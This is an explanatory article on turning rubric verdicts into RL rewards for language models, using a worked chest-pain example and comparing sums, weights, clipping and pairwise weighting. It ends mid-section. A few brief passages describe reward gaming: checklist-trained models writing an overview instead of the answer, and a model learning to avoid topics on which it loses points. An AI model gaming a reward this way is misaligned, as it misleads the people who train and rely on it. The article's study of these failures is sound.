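# Combining rubric scores into one reward: sums, weights, vetoes, saturation and correlated criteria

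## How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading work. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, traces the idea to educational measurement, where a rubric turns an unspoken sense of quality into standards that different markers can apply in the same way. Developers of language models first used rubrics to evaluate finished models. Since about 2025 they have also used them in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model writes answers, receives a score for each one, and becomes more likely to write the kind that scored well. That score is the reward. A rubric produces many verdicts, but this kind of training requires a single number. The function that turns the verdicts into that number is the aggregation rule, and developers have much freedom in choosing it.

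In the form that now seems most common, each prompt has its own rubric, which is a list of criteria. A criterion is a short statement that is either true or false of an answer, for instance that the answer gives the right formula. A judge, which is itself a language model, reads the answer and scores each criterion, usually 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Some criteria need no judge. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a collection of about 110,000 prompts with rubrics, uses ordinary code to check format and word count. Each criterion also has a weight, a number for how much it counts. Most criteria describe something good and have positive weights, but a penalty criterion describes a fault and has a negative weight, so an answer that meets it loses points.

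### Why grade with a list at all

Some tasks do not need a rubric. A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run code against its tests, and the result serves directly as the reward. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it has worked very well where it applies. It does not apply to tasks such as advising a worried patient, because many different answers would be good and string comparison cannot identify them.

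The older solution to this is a reward model, a network trained on many human comparisons to predict which of two answers people prefer. Reward models tend to favor surface features such as length and formatting. A cheaper method is to ask a judge for an overall rating from 1 to 10, which leaves the judge to decide what a good answer would contain.

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, found that language models were more accurate when asked a narrow question, such as whether a text contains an apology, than when asked to rate the text against a long policy. So the researchers broke their policy on unsafe requests into yes/no propositions, such as "the response contains judgmental language", and had a grader model estimate the probability that each was true. A weighted sum of those estimates went into the reward. Narrow questions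 help only if the grader is good enough. On 518 answers that the researchers had labelled by hand, their largest grader was right 93.6% of the time on average and their smallest 43.8%, which is worse than chance. This method had most of the parts of a rubric reward, but the propositions covered only one policy, mainly how to refuse and when not to, and the researchers added the weighted sum to the score of an ordinary reward model.

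### Rubrics as Rewards

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a Scale AI paper, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) dropped the reward model and based the entire reward on a rubric written for each prompt. They collected about 20,000 medical prompts and about as many scientific ones. For each prompt, a strong language model used the question and a reference answer to write a rubric averaging seven or eight items, each labelled Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall.

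One of their medical prompts is about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. Applying the correct formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents each have weight 5. Explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first has weight 4, and noting how severe the deficit is has weight 2. The pitfall, with weight −1, is failing to mention the danger of correcting too fast. In the training runs, the researchers reworded the pitfalls as positive statements ("The response avoids misinformation") that earned credit when true, so these experiments apparently did not really test negative weights.

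The model in training was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and the judge was GPT-4o-mini. The main test was HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with grading criteria that physicians wrote. The best rubric-trained model scored up to 31% higher there, in relative terms, than the same model after training on plain 1-to-10 ratings, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. (In that best variant the judge saw the whole rubric but returned one overall score instead of separate verdicts.)

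The 31% gain was measured on HealthBench, which is itself scored with rubrics. That gives a model trained on rubrics some advantage, so the multiple-choice result is probably a fairer guide to how far the skill carries over. Some of the gain may also come from the reference answers, since the rubrics were distilled from them and the plain-rating judge never saw them. A smaller experiment, with 1,000 HealthBench prompts held out for testing, helps separate the effect of the rubrics from that of the reference answers. Training on plain ratings gave a score of 23.9%, which rose to 31.7% when the rating judge could see the reference answer. Rubrics written without a reference answer reached 32.0%, and rubrics written with one reached 35.9%. So rubrics seem to add about eight points even without expert knowledge behind them, and the reference answer adds about four more.

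Gunjal and colleagues found that a model trained with the same four criteria for every prompt (correct, complete, concise, helpful) did worse than one trained with prompt-specific rubrics. Rubrics helped most when the judge was weak. They raised the trained model's score from 22.0% to 26.7% with a 7-billion-parameter judge, and from 25.3% to 27.9% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), from the same month, takes a similar approach, extracting a checklist from each instruction and training on it. By December, the *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) described a system that writes long research reports and gets its main reward from a rubric with positive and negative weights. Its developers trained a special judge because checking one report against a full rubric would have taken dozens of calls to a large model.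 Rubrics also grew longer, with medical and writing prompts in *RubricHub* averaging more than 30 criteria each.

### What is checked, and how the verdicts combine

Early in the checklist research, models trained to complete the checklist sometimes wrote a high-level overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. The choice of criteria or the aggregation rule could be at fault in such a failure, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) separates the two. The criteria determine what the judge checks, and the aggregation rule determines how the judge's verdicts combine into a reward. A developer can change either without changing the other. The paper's controlled comparisons change only the aggregation rule and keep the criteria and training algorithm fixed.

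The usual rule is a weighted sum, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), often divided by the total positive weight to give a weighted mean. Any rule of this kind loses information. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, point out that quite different patterns of verdicts can add up to the same reward. An answer that earns ten points for one serious matter then gets the same reward as an answer that earns ten for several small courtesies. This can happen even if every verdict is correct and the criteria are exactly the ones an expert would have picked, because the tie comes from adding the scores.

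### From reward to learning

How much a tie like that matters depends on what training does with the number. Most of the work on rubric rewards uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics, or a close relative of it. It goes like this:

1. Take one prompt and sample several answers to it from the current model. These are the rollout group. Gunjal and colleagues used 16 answers per prompt, *DeepSeekMath* 64.
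2. Give each answer its reward.
3. Subtract the group's average reward from each.
4. Divide by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around their average.
5. Adjust the model so that answers with a positive result become more likely and answers with a negative result less likely, in proportion to the size of the result.

The result of step 4 is the answer's advantage. For answer $i$ in a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$,

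$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose four answers have rewards 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the advantages are roughly −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Dividing by $G - 1$ instead of $G$ when computing the standard deviation would give ±1.16 and ±0.39. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate, and adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. In the standard version, every word of an answer receives that answer's advantage, so the training signal doesn't show which criterion earned the reward or which sentence met it.

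Adding 0.1 to all four rewards raises the mean by 0.1 and leaves the advantages unchanged. Doubling all the rewards also doubles the standard deviation, so the advantages again stay the same. The training signal in GRPO therefore depends only on how each reward compares with the others in its group. GRPO discourages an answer with a reward of 0.8 if the others average 0.9, and reinforces an answer with a reward of 0.2 if the others average 0.1.

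When every answer in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, whether the answers were all excellent or all dreadful. This happens often with a pass/fail reward. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hard prompt on which the model succeeds one time in ten. In a group of eight, the chance that all eight fail is $0.9^8$, or about 43%. So the prompts on which the model most needs to improve often give it nothing to learn from. *DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO for tasks with checkable answers, discards prompts on which the whole group succeeds or the whole group fails, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of prompts with mixed results.

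A rubric can also help, because partial credit can separate answers that a pass/fail test would score the same. Bansal and colleagues tested this on a small model that rewrites search queries. Only 6.5% of groups had any spread in their rewards under a pass/fail reward, compared with 44% under a reward that combined search results with a four-criterion rubric. More than half of the groups still had no spread, which is somewhat at odds with the paper's remark that a graded reward almost always distinguishes the answers in a group, so how much partial credit reduces ties needs to be measured.

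The division in step 4 can make a tiny difference in reward affect training as much as a large one. Take one group with rewards 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81, and another with 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. If we ignore the small constant in the denominator, both groups have the same advantages: about −0.58 for the first three answers and 1.73 for the last. A trivial criterion can therefore steer training whenever it is the only thing that separates the answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) discusses a proposal to drop the division because it gives more weight to questions on which the answers vary little. Dropping it, however, puts less weight on questions where nearly every answer was wrong and a few were right, and those may be the valuable ones.

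When someone chooses an aggregation rule, the absolute scores it produces therefore matter less than how it ranks the answers to a single prompt and how far apart it scores them.

### Four answers to one patient

We can compare the rules on one invented example. A user reports pain in the chest and jaw, which together can mean a heart attack. The rubric has six criteria, C1 to C6, and the model has produced a rollout group of four answers, P, Q, R and S. The table gives the judge's verdicts, which we assume are all correct.

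| Criterion | Weight | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1: says to seek emergency care now | 5 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| C2: names possible causes | 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| C3: explains possible causes | 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| C4: lists warning signs | 2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| C5: clear, kind tone | 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| C6: recommends an unsafe drug dose (penalty) | −4 | no | no | yes | no |

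P is short and only tells the user, kindly, to get emergency help. Q carefully explains the causes and warning signs of chest pain but never tells the user to go to hospital now. R contains everything a good answer should, but also recommends a drug dose that could harm the person who takes it. S tells the user to get emergency care and lists the warning signs, but doesn't explain the causes.

Of the four, S is easy to rank above P, because it does everything P does and also lists the warning signs. Q is harder to place. It gives better information than P on every point except the one that might save the user's life, and two of its points, naming the causes and explaining them, are arguably one. R is harder still, because it sends the user to hospital, which Q does not, but may also poison them before they get there. Readers who write down their own ranking now, before doing any arithmetic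 with the weights, can later compare it with the ranking each rule produces.

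## Sums and averages

The simplest aggregation rule adds up the weights of the criteria that an answer meets. Write $m$ for the number of criteria in the rubric, $w_j$ for the weight of criterion $j$, and $s_j$ for the judge's verdict on it, either 1 or 0. The raw sum is

$$R_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j s_j .$$

If every weight is 1, the raw sum is the number of criteria that the answer meets, and dividing it by $m$ gives the plain mean, the fraction of criteria met.

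Most rubric rewards use unequal weights and divide by their total. The weighted mean is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j s_j}{\sum_{j:\, w_j > 0} w_j} .$$

Only the positive weights go into the denominator, so an answer that meets every positive criterion and commits no fault gets exactly 1. An answer with few merits and a serious fault can fall below 0. Some developers then clip the result, which means replacing any score below 0 with 0. (They usually write the clip as a restriction to the range from 0 to 1, but this formula can't exceed 1 anyway.)

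HealthBench uses this formula, and physicians give each criterion between −10 and 10 points. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a UK government port of the benchmark, gives the example of a woman with diabetes who is afraid of needles. Four positive criteria are worth 5, 7, 6 and 4 points. Making up clinical information loses 8 points, and an overly complex explanation loses 2. An answer that meets all four positive criteria without either fault gets 22/22. One that addresses only the fear of needles and makes up clinical information gets (6 − 8)/22, or −0.09.

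### The four answers, scored

The positive criteria in the chest-pain rubric add up to 12 points. P earns 5 for sending the user to emergency care and 1 for tone. Q earns 2 each for naming causes, explaining them and listing warning signs, plus 1 for tone. R earns all 12 and loses 4 for the unsafe dose. S earns 5 for sending the user to emergency care, 2 for meeting one of the 2-point criteria and 1 for tone.

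| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Weighted mean | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Advantage in GRPO | −1.51 | −0.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Mean with equal weights | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Advantage in GRPO | −1.51 | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.30 |

Under the weighted mean, training discourages P most, even though P is one of the three answers that tell the user to go to hospital. It discourages Q, the one answer that doesn't, only a fifth as strongly. R and S tie, because R loses 4 points for the unsafe dose but earns 4 more than S for naming and explaining the causes. Training therefore encourages the model to write like R as much as like S. Readers who rank S alone at the top and P above Q disagree with both results, even though the judge got every verdict right.

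With equal weights, each positive criterion counts 1 and the penalty counts −1. The advantages happen to be the same four numbers as before, but with those of Q and S swapped. Training now reinforces Q, which leaves someone with a possible heart attack at home, and discourages S, which handles the situation best. Only the weight of 5 on C1 had kept S above Q. Lifting P above Q as well would take a weight of more than 6.

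### When the division matters

The raw sum and the weighted mean give identical advantages here. In standard GRPO this is true for any rubric, because dividing by the total positive weight rescales every reward in the group by the same factor, which cancels when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Some implementations add a small constant to that standard deviation, which makes the advantages differ slightly.

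Choosing between a raw sum and a weighted mean does matter if training subtracts the group's average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With raw sums, the four answers get advantages of −1.25, −0.25, 0.75 and 0.75. If another prompt has a rubric with ten times the total weight and a similar pattern of verdicts, its answers get advantages ten times as large and have ten times as much influence on the model. This would be a problem for anyone mixing datasets, since some rubrics have seven or eight criteria and others more than 30. The weighted mean gives advantages of about −0.10, −0.02, 0.06 and 0.06 for both prompts.

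The scale also matters when the rubric is only part of the reward. Suppose a developer subtracts 0.5 from any answer that runs too long, and only R does. With a raw sum, R's reward drops from 8 to 7.5 and still beats Q's, but with a weighted mean it drops from 0.67 to 0.17 and R comes last by a wide margin.

Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) faced this choice in *RUBAS*, where they trained agents that use software tools. They rescaled each weighted average $p$ from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 1 by computing $2p - 1$. They deducted 0.6 when an agent left its reasoning trace empty, and gave a fixed reward of −0.5 to any run that hit the length limit before finishing. The 0.6 deduction equals 30% of the rescaled rubric score's range. Without the rescaling, it would have equalled 60%.

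The rescaling also changes how a bad finished run compares with an unfinished one, which scores −0.5. Leaving aside a separate penalty for breaking strict criteria, a finished run scores lower than an unfinished one if $p$ is below 0.25, or below 0.55 if its reasoning trace is empty. Without the rescaling, a finished run that shows its reasoning could never score lower than an unfinished one.

Finally, a developer may want to compare scores between prompts, for example to see which ones the model handles poorly. *OPD Before RL* (2026), a study of rubric-based training on several datasets, warns that absolute scores are not directly comparable across datasets. The weighted mean fixes the top of each scale at 1, but the bottom depends on the penalties. The worst possible score is −4/12 (−0.33) on the chest-pain rubric and −10/22 (−0.45) on the diabetes one.

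### What to divide by when there are penalties

One way to fix the bottom of the scale comes from Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a benchmark of 1,100 tasks that professionals in finance and law wrote. For overall results they follow HealthBench. To compare kinds of criteria, such as legal accuracy and handling of uncertainty, they use a min-normalized score. If $W^+$ is the total of the positive weights and $W^-$ is the total size of the negative ones, the score is

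$$R_{\text{min}} = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j s_j + W^-}{W^+ + W^-} .$$

The worst possible answer now gets 0 and the best gets 1. The researchers needed this because, on some tasks, all the criteria of one kind were penalties, so the ordinary formula would have divided by zero.

On the chest-pain rubric, $W^-$ is 4, so P gets 10/16, Q gets 11/16, and R and S get 12/16. The GRPO advantages stay the same, since the formula only shifts and rescales the raw sum. The scores look higher, though, and a blank answer gets 4/16, or 0.25, for doing no harm.

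Akyürek and colleagues also point out that the ordinary weighted mean depends on whether a criterion is worded as a penalty or a reward. *OPD Before RL* quotes a HealthBench rubric for a person with neck strain, in which an answer loses 5 points if it fails to advise professional help for worsening symptoms. Two of the positive criteria are worth 9 and 6 points. Counting just these three, an answer that meets both positive criteria but leaves out the advice gets (15 − 5)/15, or 0.67. If the rubric instead awarded 5 points for giving the advice, the same answer would get 15/20, or 0.75. Min-normalized scoring gives 0.75 either way. In GRPO the wording doesn't matter as long as the judge is equally accurate on both versions. That is worth checking, because detecting an omission and detecting a statement may not be equally easy.

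*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares HealthBench scores under the original treatment of penalties with scores under a second one. Differences on each prompt stayed proportional, as expected algebraically for a rule that shifts and rescales scores. Successive versions of the trained model also kept the same order, which was less certain because each prompt has its own scale and averaging over prompts could have reversed a close result.

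Gunjal and colleagues' published formula divides by the sum of all the weights. Their weights were all positive because they had reworded the pitfalls as positive statements, so the formula amounts to the min-normalized score. With negative weights, the sum can be negative, and dividing by it reverses the ranking. If the penalty for an unsafe dose in the chest-pain rubric were −14, the weights would add up to −2. P would get −3, Q −3.5 and S −4, while R, with a raw sum of −2, would get +1. The heavier penalty would make training strongly reinforce R, the answer with the dangerous dose.

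### Clipping at zero

According to Inspect Evals, a single HealthBench conversation can have a negative score, and only the final average is clipped to the range from 0 to 1. Akyürek and colleagues describe the same order when they adopt the method, and so does *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026). *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) instead prints pseudocode that clips each answer's score, but the first reading has much more support. The two can give quite different results. If a model scores 0.8 on one conversation and −0.4 on another, its average is 0.2 under the first reading and 0.4 if each score is clipped first. Clipping each score also means that a harmful answer with a negative score counts the same as a blank one.

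A newer version, HealthBench Professional, keeps the clip at the end and adds a correction for length. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula as

$$s_{\text{len}} = s - c(\ell - 2000),$$

where $s$ is the weighted mean for one answer, $\ell$ is its length in characters and $c$ is $2.94 \times 10^{-5}$. An answer of 3,000 characters therefore loses about 0.03, or three points on the usual scale of 100, and an answer shorter than 2,000 characters gains a little. The correction can be large in practice. In the same report, Claude Opus 5 drops from 67.94 to 57.76 on this benchmark. As *InclusionMed* (2026) also describes, the scorer corrects each answer, averages the results and clips only the mean. With this correction a short, perfect answer can score above 1, so the upper limit would matter too if the scorer clipped each answer.

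In training, each answer needs its own reward, so a developer who wants a clip has to apply it answer by answer. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does this in its standard weighted-sum reward. None of the four chest-pain answers scores below zero, so the clip leaves them alone. Now suppose a weaker model writes four others:

- one recommends the unsafe dose and does nothing else (−4 points)
- one recommends it kindly (−3)
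- one recommends it kindly and lists warning signs (−1)
- one is vague, curt and useless (0)

Without clipping, the advantages are −1.26, −0.63, 0.63 and 1.26, and the model learns to stop recommending the dose. With clipping, all four rewards are 0, so the advantages are too, and the model learns nothing from the prompt even though most of its responses are dangerous.

Even if a fifth answer in that group were good, the clip would still remove the difference between useless and harmful answers. Training would reinforce the good answer but discourage the other four equally. A larger penalty wouldn't help, since those answers are already at the floor. This probably matters most early in training and with rubrics that have heavy penalties.

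Clipping can still help, because one terrible answer can inflate the standard deviation and shrink the differences among the other answers' advantages. In a group with rewards of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and −1, the three decent answers get advantages of 0.43, 0.57 and 0.72. If the developer clips −1 to 0, they get 0.19, 0.56 and 0.93, so the model gets a clearer signal about which of them is best. A lower floor, say at −0.5, would keep some of the benefits of both clipping and not clipping. Min-normalizing avoids negative rewards without creating ties, but it leaves the terrible answer just as far from the rest.

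### Criteria that do not apply

Some criteria apply only in certain cases. A rubric for spreadsheets might include a criterion for correct currency conversions, but many spreadsheets contain none. The usual solution is to leave a criterion out of both the numerator and the denominator when it doesn't apply. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) does this with a plain mean, so if $n$ criteria apply, each is worth $100/n$ points.

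*MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark for agents that build financial spreadsheets, has 129 criteria, 36 of which apply only to some tasks. When one of these doesn't apply, the benchmark divides its weight among the other criteria in its category in proportion to their own weights, so the category's total weight stays the same. The benchmark also discounts a few criteria that an agent could largely meet by repeating the input. Because a weighted mean divides by the total weight, which shrinks when any weight is cut, a criterion's share of the score falls by less than its weight does. In one example, a criterion's weight was cut to 35% of its original value, but its share of the score fell only to about 45% of what it had been.

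In MBABench-2.0 the task determines which criteria apply, so every answer to a task has the same denominator. If the judge decides this after reading each answer, the denominators can differ, which can distort the ranking. Suppose the judge marks C3, "explains possible causes", as not applicable whenever an answer names no causes. P and S name none, so their denominators shrink from 12 to 10. P rises from 0.50 to 0.60 and S from 0.67 to 0.80, while Q stays at 0.58 and R at 0.67. P now scores higher than Q, although neither answer has changed.

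P and S gained by omitting a topic the rubric was meant to test, though a doctor might prefer the resulting ranking. On another prompt, that topic could be the important one. GRPO can't remove this effect, because the divisor now differs between answers in the same group. In principle, a model could learn to avoid any subject on which it tends to lose points.

One remedy is to decide which criteria apply by looking only at the prompt. Another is to leave the other weights unchanged when a criterion is dropped. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) compares answers on each criterion separately and sets a criterion aside if, for instance, too few answers in the group have a valid score on it. That criterion then contributes zero, and the others keep their original weights.

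### Leaving the total to the judge

Every rule so far uses explicit aggregation, in which the judge gives separate verdicts and a formula combines them. In implicit aggregation, the judge receives the prompt, the answer and the whole rubric, and returns one overall score. Gunjal and colleagues asked for a whole number from 1 to 10 and rescaled it to between 0 and 1. They told the judge to consider all the criteria "holistically" and to give lower scores to answers that violated several of them. They left the judge to decide how much an unsafe dose should count against a good explanation.

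An earlier version of their paper compares the two methods on a subset of 1,000 HealthBench conversations and on GPQA-Diamond, again training Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. o3-mini and GPT-4o wrote the rubrics.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench subset | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Plain 1-to-10 rating, no rubric | 24.9% | 34.1% |
| Explicit, rubrics by o3-mini | 25.6% | 33.3% |
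| Explicit, rubrics by GPT-4o | 29.8% | 30.3% |
| Implicit, rubrics by o3-mini | 31.1% | 38.6% |
| Implicit, rubrics by GPT-4o | 31.9% | 36.6% |

Implicit aggregation scored higher than explicit aggregation in all four comparisons. Its lead on the HealthBench subset was 5.5 points with o3-mini's rubrics and 2.1 with GPT-4o's, so explicit aggregation, the weighted mean, seems to depend more than implicit aggregation on which model writes the rubric. On the science test, explicit aggregation did slightly worse than having no rubric at all. Those results are noisy, with standard deviations of about one to five points over four repetitions of the test. Repeating the test also doesn't show how much the result would vary if the researchers trained the model again.

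The result is more convincing because explicit training lost even on HealthBench, which itself adds up separate verdicts and so might have been expected to favor it. Gunjal and colleagues attribute the result to a judge's ability to adapt the balance between criteria to each prompt, which fixed weights chosen by hand can't do. This is plausible, but the comparison also changed how the criteria were presented. The explicit judge considered each criterion by itself, while the implicit judge saw them all together, and that may have affected how well it read the answer. A cleaner test would collect all the verdicts in one call, add them up in code, and compare the result with an overall score from a judge given the same list.

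Implicit aggregation also requires fewer judge calls. With 16 answers per prompt and 7.5 criteria on average, separate verdicts take about 120 calls per prompt, while overall scores take 16. With 30 criteria, separate verdicts would take 480. A developer can reduce that number by asking for all the verdicts at once, but the judge's verdict on one criterion may then influence its verdict on the next.

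With an implicit judge, the developer mostly loses the ability to see where a reward came from. If an explicit sum gives R 8/12, anyone can look up the verdicts, find that the unsafe dose lowered the score by exactly 4 points, and change that number. If an implicit judge gives R a 7, it may have missed the dose or treated it as minor, and we can't tell which from the score alone. The effect of weights is also harder to control. In a separate experiment with implicit aggregation, Gunjal and colleagues removed the weights from the rubrics, and the trained model scored 37.6% on the HealthBench subset, compared with 37.2% when the judge had them. A developer therefore can't assume that raising the weight of a safety criterion will do much to change an implicit judge's scores.

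Even so, in a later medical experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* that kept the criteria fixed, scoring the whole list at once again did better than adding up the scores for each criterion.

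## Setting the weights

An explicit sum needs a weight for every criterion, and the simplest choice is to make all the weights equal. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a question about the capital of France to show how this can go wrong. One answer correctly says Paris. Another names the wrong city but has a heading and a friendly closing, so it wins when each criterion is worth one point. Equal weights caused a similar problem with the chest-pain answers, ranking Q, which never sends the user to hospital, above S.

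### Points from experts

People who know the subject can set the weights, as physicians did for HealthBench. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes how this was done for ResearcherBench, a benchmark of 65 questions about AI research. Its researchers wrote 931 criteria and gave a weight of 3 to the 14% that covered core findings, 2 to another 51%, and 1 to the remaining 35%, which covered details that would be nice to have. This work is slow and expensive, and a training set may contain 100,000 rubrics.

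Experts' weights may also be less reliable than one would hope. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, examined 60 rubrics that human experts had written, half for professional tasks and half for work at a computer's command line. For each task they had GPT-5.5 invent five expert personas. The panel for a task on ambulance heart care, for example, included a medical director, a paramedic and a cardiologist. Each persona then marked each criterion as essential or not. If $n$ of $N$ panelists call a criterion essential, its content validity ratio is

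$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n - N/2}{N/2},$$

so five votes out of five give 1, four give 0.6 and none gives −1. The researchers then computed the rank correlation between these ratios and the sizes of the experts' weights.

In 12 rubrics every criterion had the same ratio, so there was no ranking to compare. Among the other 48 the average correlation was only 0.195, and in 10 it was negative, so the experts tended to give more points to criteria the panel rated less necessary. All five panel members are the same language model, GPT-5.5, playing different roles, although the paper's abstract calls them an expert panel. The result therefore shows that human experts and GPT-5.5 disagree about importance, and GPT-5.5 could be wrong. Five yes-or-no votes also allow only six different ratios, so many criteria tie and each correlation is rough. The low average is probably more informative than the number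 of negative correlations.

Aich and colleagues also asked how much of its score an answer keeps if it misses one criterion that most of the panel called essential and gets everything else right. With $W^+$ and $W^-$ again standing for the total sizes of the positive and negative weights, the figure for a rubric is

$$\max_{i \,\in\, \text{essential}} \left( 1 - \frac{|w_i|}{W^+ + W^-} \right).$$

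The average was 0.95. On the chest-pain rubric, the figure would be 1 − 5/16, or 0.69, if C1 were the only essential criterion. Long rubrics automatically raise the figure, since each of 20 equally weighted criteria is worth only 5% of the total, but the penalty for missing something essential is still small.

Bad weights are also hard to spot by reading a rubric. When the researchers moved weight from essential criteria to the others without changing the wording, the average correlation fell from 0.19 to −0.52 at the mildest setting. Sixteen of 17 other quality measures did not change, because they depend only on the wording of the criteria.

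### Levels and numbers from a language model

Developers who can't afford experts usually ask a language model for the weights. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 give each criterion a weight from 1 to 3. The instructions reserved 3 for criteria that, if failed, would leave the user frustrated or the answer completely incorrect.

A scale that short limits what the weights can do. Suppose C1 gets the maximum of 3 and C2 to C5 get the minimum of 1. P and Q then tie at 4 points, and if the model gives a 2 to any of the three criteria on causes and warning signs, Q wins. (Zhang and colleagues say themselves that a weighted average is not optimal. They chose the simplest rule because they were studying the quality of the criteria.)

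The other common method is to have the model choose a label, such as Gunjal and colleagues' Essential, Important and Optional, and let the developer set the weight of each label. The developer can change the weight of "Essential" in every rubric at once without rerunning the model. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same arrangement with two labels, hard and soft. The weights in the chest-pain rubric could have come from a scheme like this, with 5 for essential, 2 for important and 1 for optional. With those weights, an essential criterion outweighs two important ones (5 to 4) but not three (5 to 6), so how well the scheme protects it depends on how many other criteria the rubric contains.

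### Comparing two criteria at a time

Asking for all the weights at once requires the model to hold the whole list in mind and express its opinion in numbers. Yang and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models are bad at this kind of thing: their ratings are inconsistent, and when they judge several attributes together, one judgment influences the next. Their alternative, Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting (ICW), asks only which of two criteria matters more. It works like this:

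1. Show a language model the prompt, the full rubric and two of its criteria, and ask which should carry more weight in grading. The model may say neither. It doesn't see any answers.
2. Ask again with the two criteria in the opposite order, because models' choices can depend on which option comes first.
3. Enter the result in a table, the comparison matrix. If the model preferred criterion $i$ to criterion $j$ both times, the entry $a_{ij}$ is a fixed number $\alpha$ greater than 1, and $a_{ji}$ is $1/\alpha$. If the two replies disagree, or the model preferred neither, both entries are 1.
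4. Find the weights $\mathbf{w}$ that satisfy $A\mathbf{w} = \lambda_{\max}\mathbf{w}$, where $A$ is the matrix and $\lambda_{\max}$ its largest eigenvalue, and scale them to add up to 1. This $\mathbf{w}$ is the principal eigenvector.
5. Check whether the comparisons fit together. If not, have the model repeat them all with its earlier judgments and reasons in view, and keep the new matrix only if it is more consistent.

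The eigenvector method comes from Thomas Saaty, who published it in 1977 as a way to set priorities. If the comparisons fitted together perfectly, each $a_{ij}$ would equal the ratio $w_i/w_j$, and for $K$ criteria $\lambda_{\max}$ would be exactly $K$. Otherwise it is larger, and the consistency index measures the excess:

$$\text{CI} = \frac{\lambda_{\max} - K}{K - 1}.$$

Random comparisons produce a higher index in longer rubrics, so ICW divides the index by its average for random matrices of the same size and compares the result with a threshold.

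Take C1 (emergency care), C4 (warning signs) and C5 (tone), with $\alpha = 2$. Suppose the model prefers C1 to both of the others and C4 to C5. The matrix is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 2 \\ 1/2 & 1 & 2 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With three criteria, a shortcut is to multiply the entries in each row and take the cube root. This gives 1.59, 1 and 0.63, which scale to weights of 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20. The largest eigenvalue is about 3.05, so the index is 0.027. The index is above zero even though the judgments are sensible, because C1 counts double C4 and C4 double C5, which implies that C1 should count four times C5, but the matrix can only record 2. Yang and colleagues prove that the weights still come out in the right order as long as the judgments contain no contradictions.

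Now suppose the model ranks C5 above C1 and leaves the other two judgments unchanged. The three judgments then form a loop. The eigenvalue rises to 3.5, the index rises to 0.25, and all three weights become one third. The revision step is meant to catch loops like this.

The comparisons rank the criteria, but $\alpha$ determines how far apart their weights are. Suppose the model ranks C1 first, C2, C3 and C4 equal second, and tone last. With $\alpha = 2$, C1 gets 0.33, the three middle criteria get 0.19 each and tone gets 0.11, so Q beats P by 0.67 to 0.44. With $\alpha = 4$, C1 gets 0.49 and P wins narrowly, 0.54 to 0.51. The lead switches at about $\alpha = 3.75$. The developer therefore still has to decide whether telling someone to go to hospital can outweigh three pieces of useful information.

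ICW requires $K(K-1)$ calls per round for $K$ criteria, which is 20 calls for five criteria and 870 for 30. With GPT-4.1, it used an average of 40,000 to 186,000 input tokens per prompt, depending on the benchmark. That is a lot of computation, but it is needed only once per prompt, however many answers training later samples. Yang and colleagues also warn that in fields like medicine the model may lack the knowledge needed to judge which criterion matters more.

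### How much better weights help

Yang and colleagues tested the weights on six benchmarks made up of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer labeled. Every method used the same criteria and verdicts, so only the weights differed. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the better answer scored higher, counting ties as half, so random guessing would score 50.

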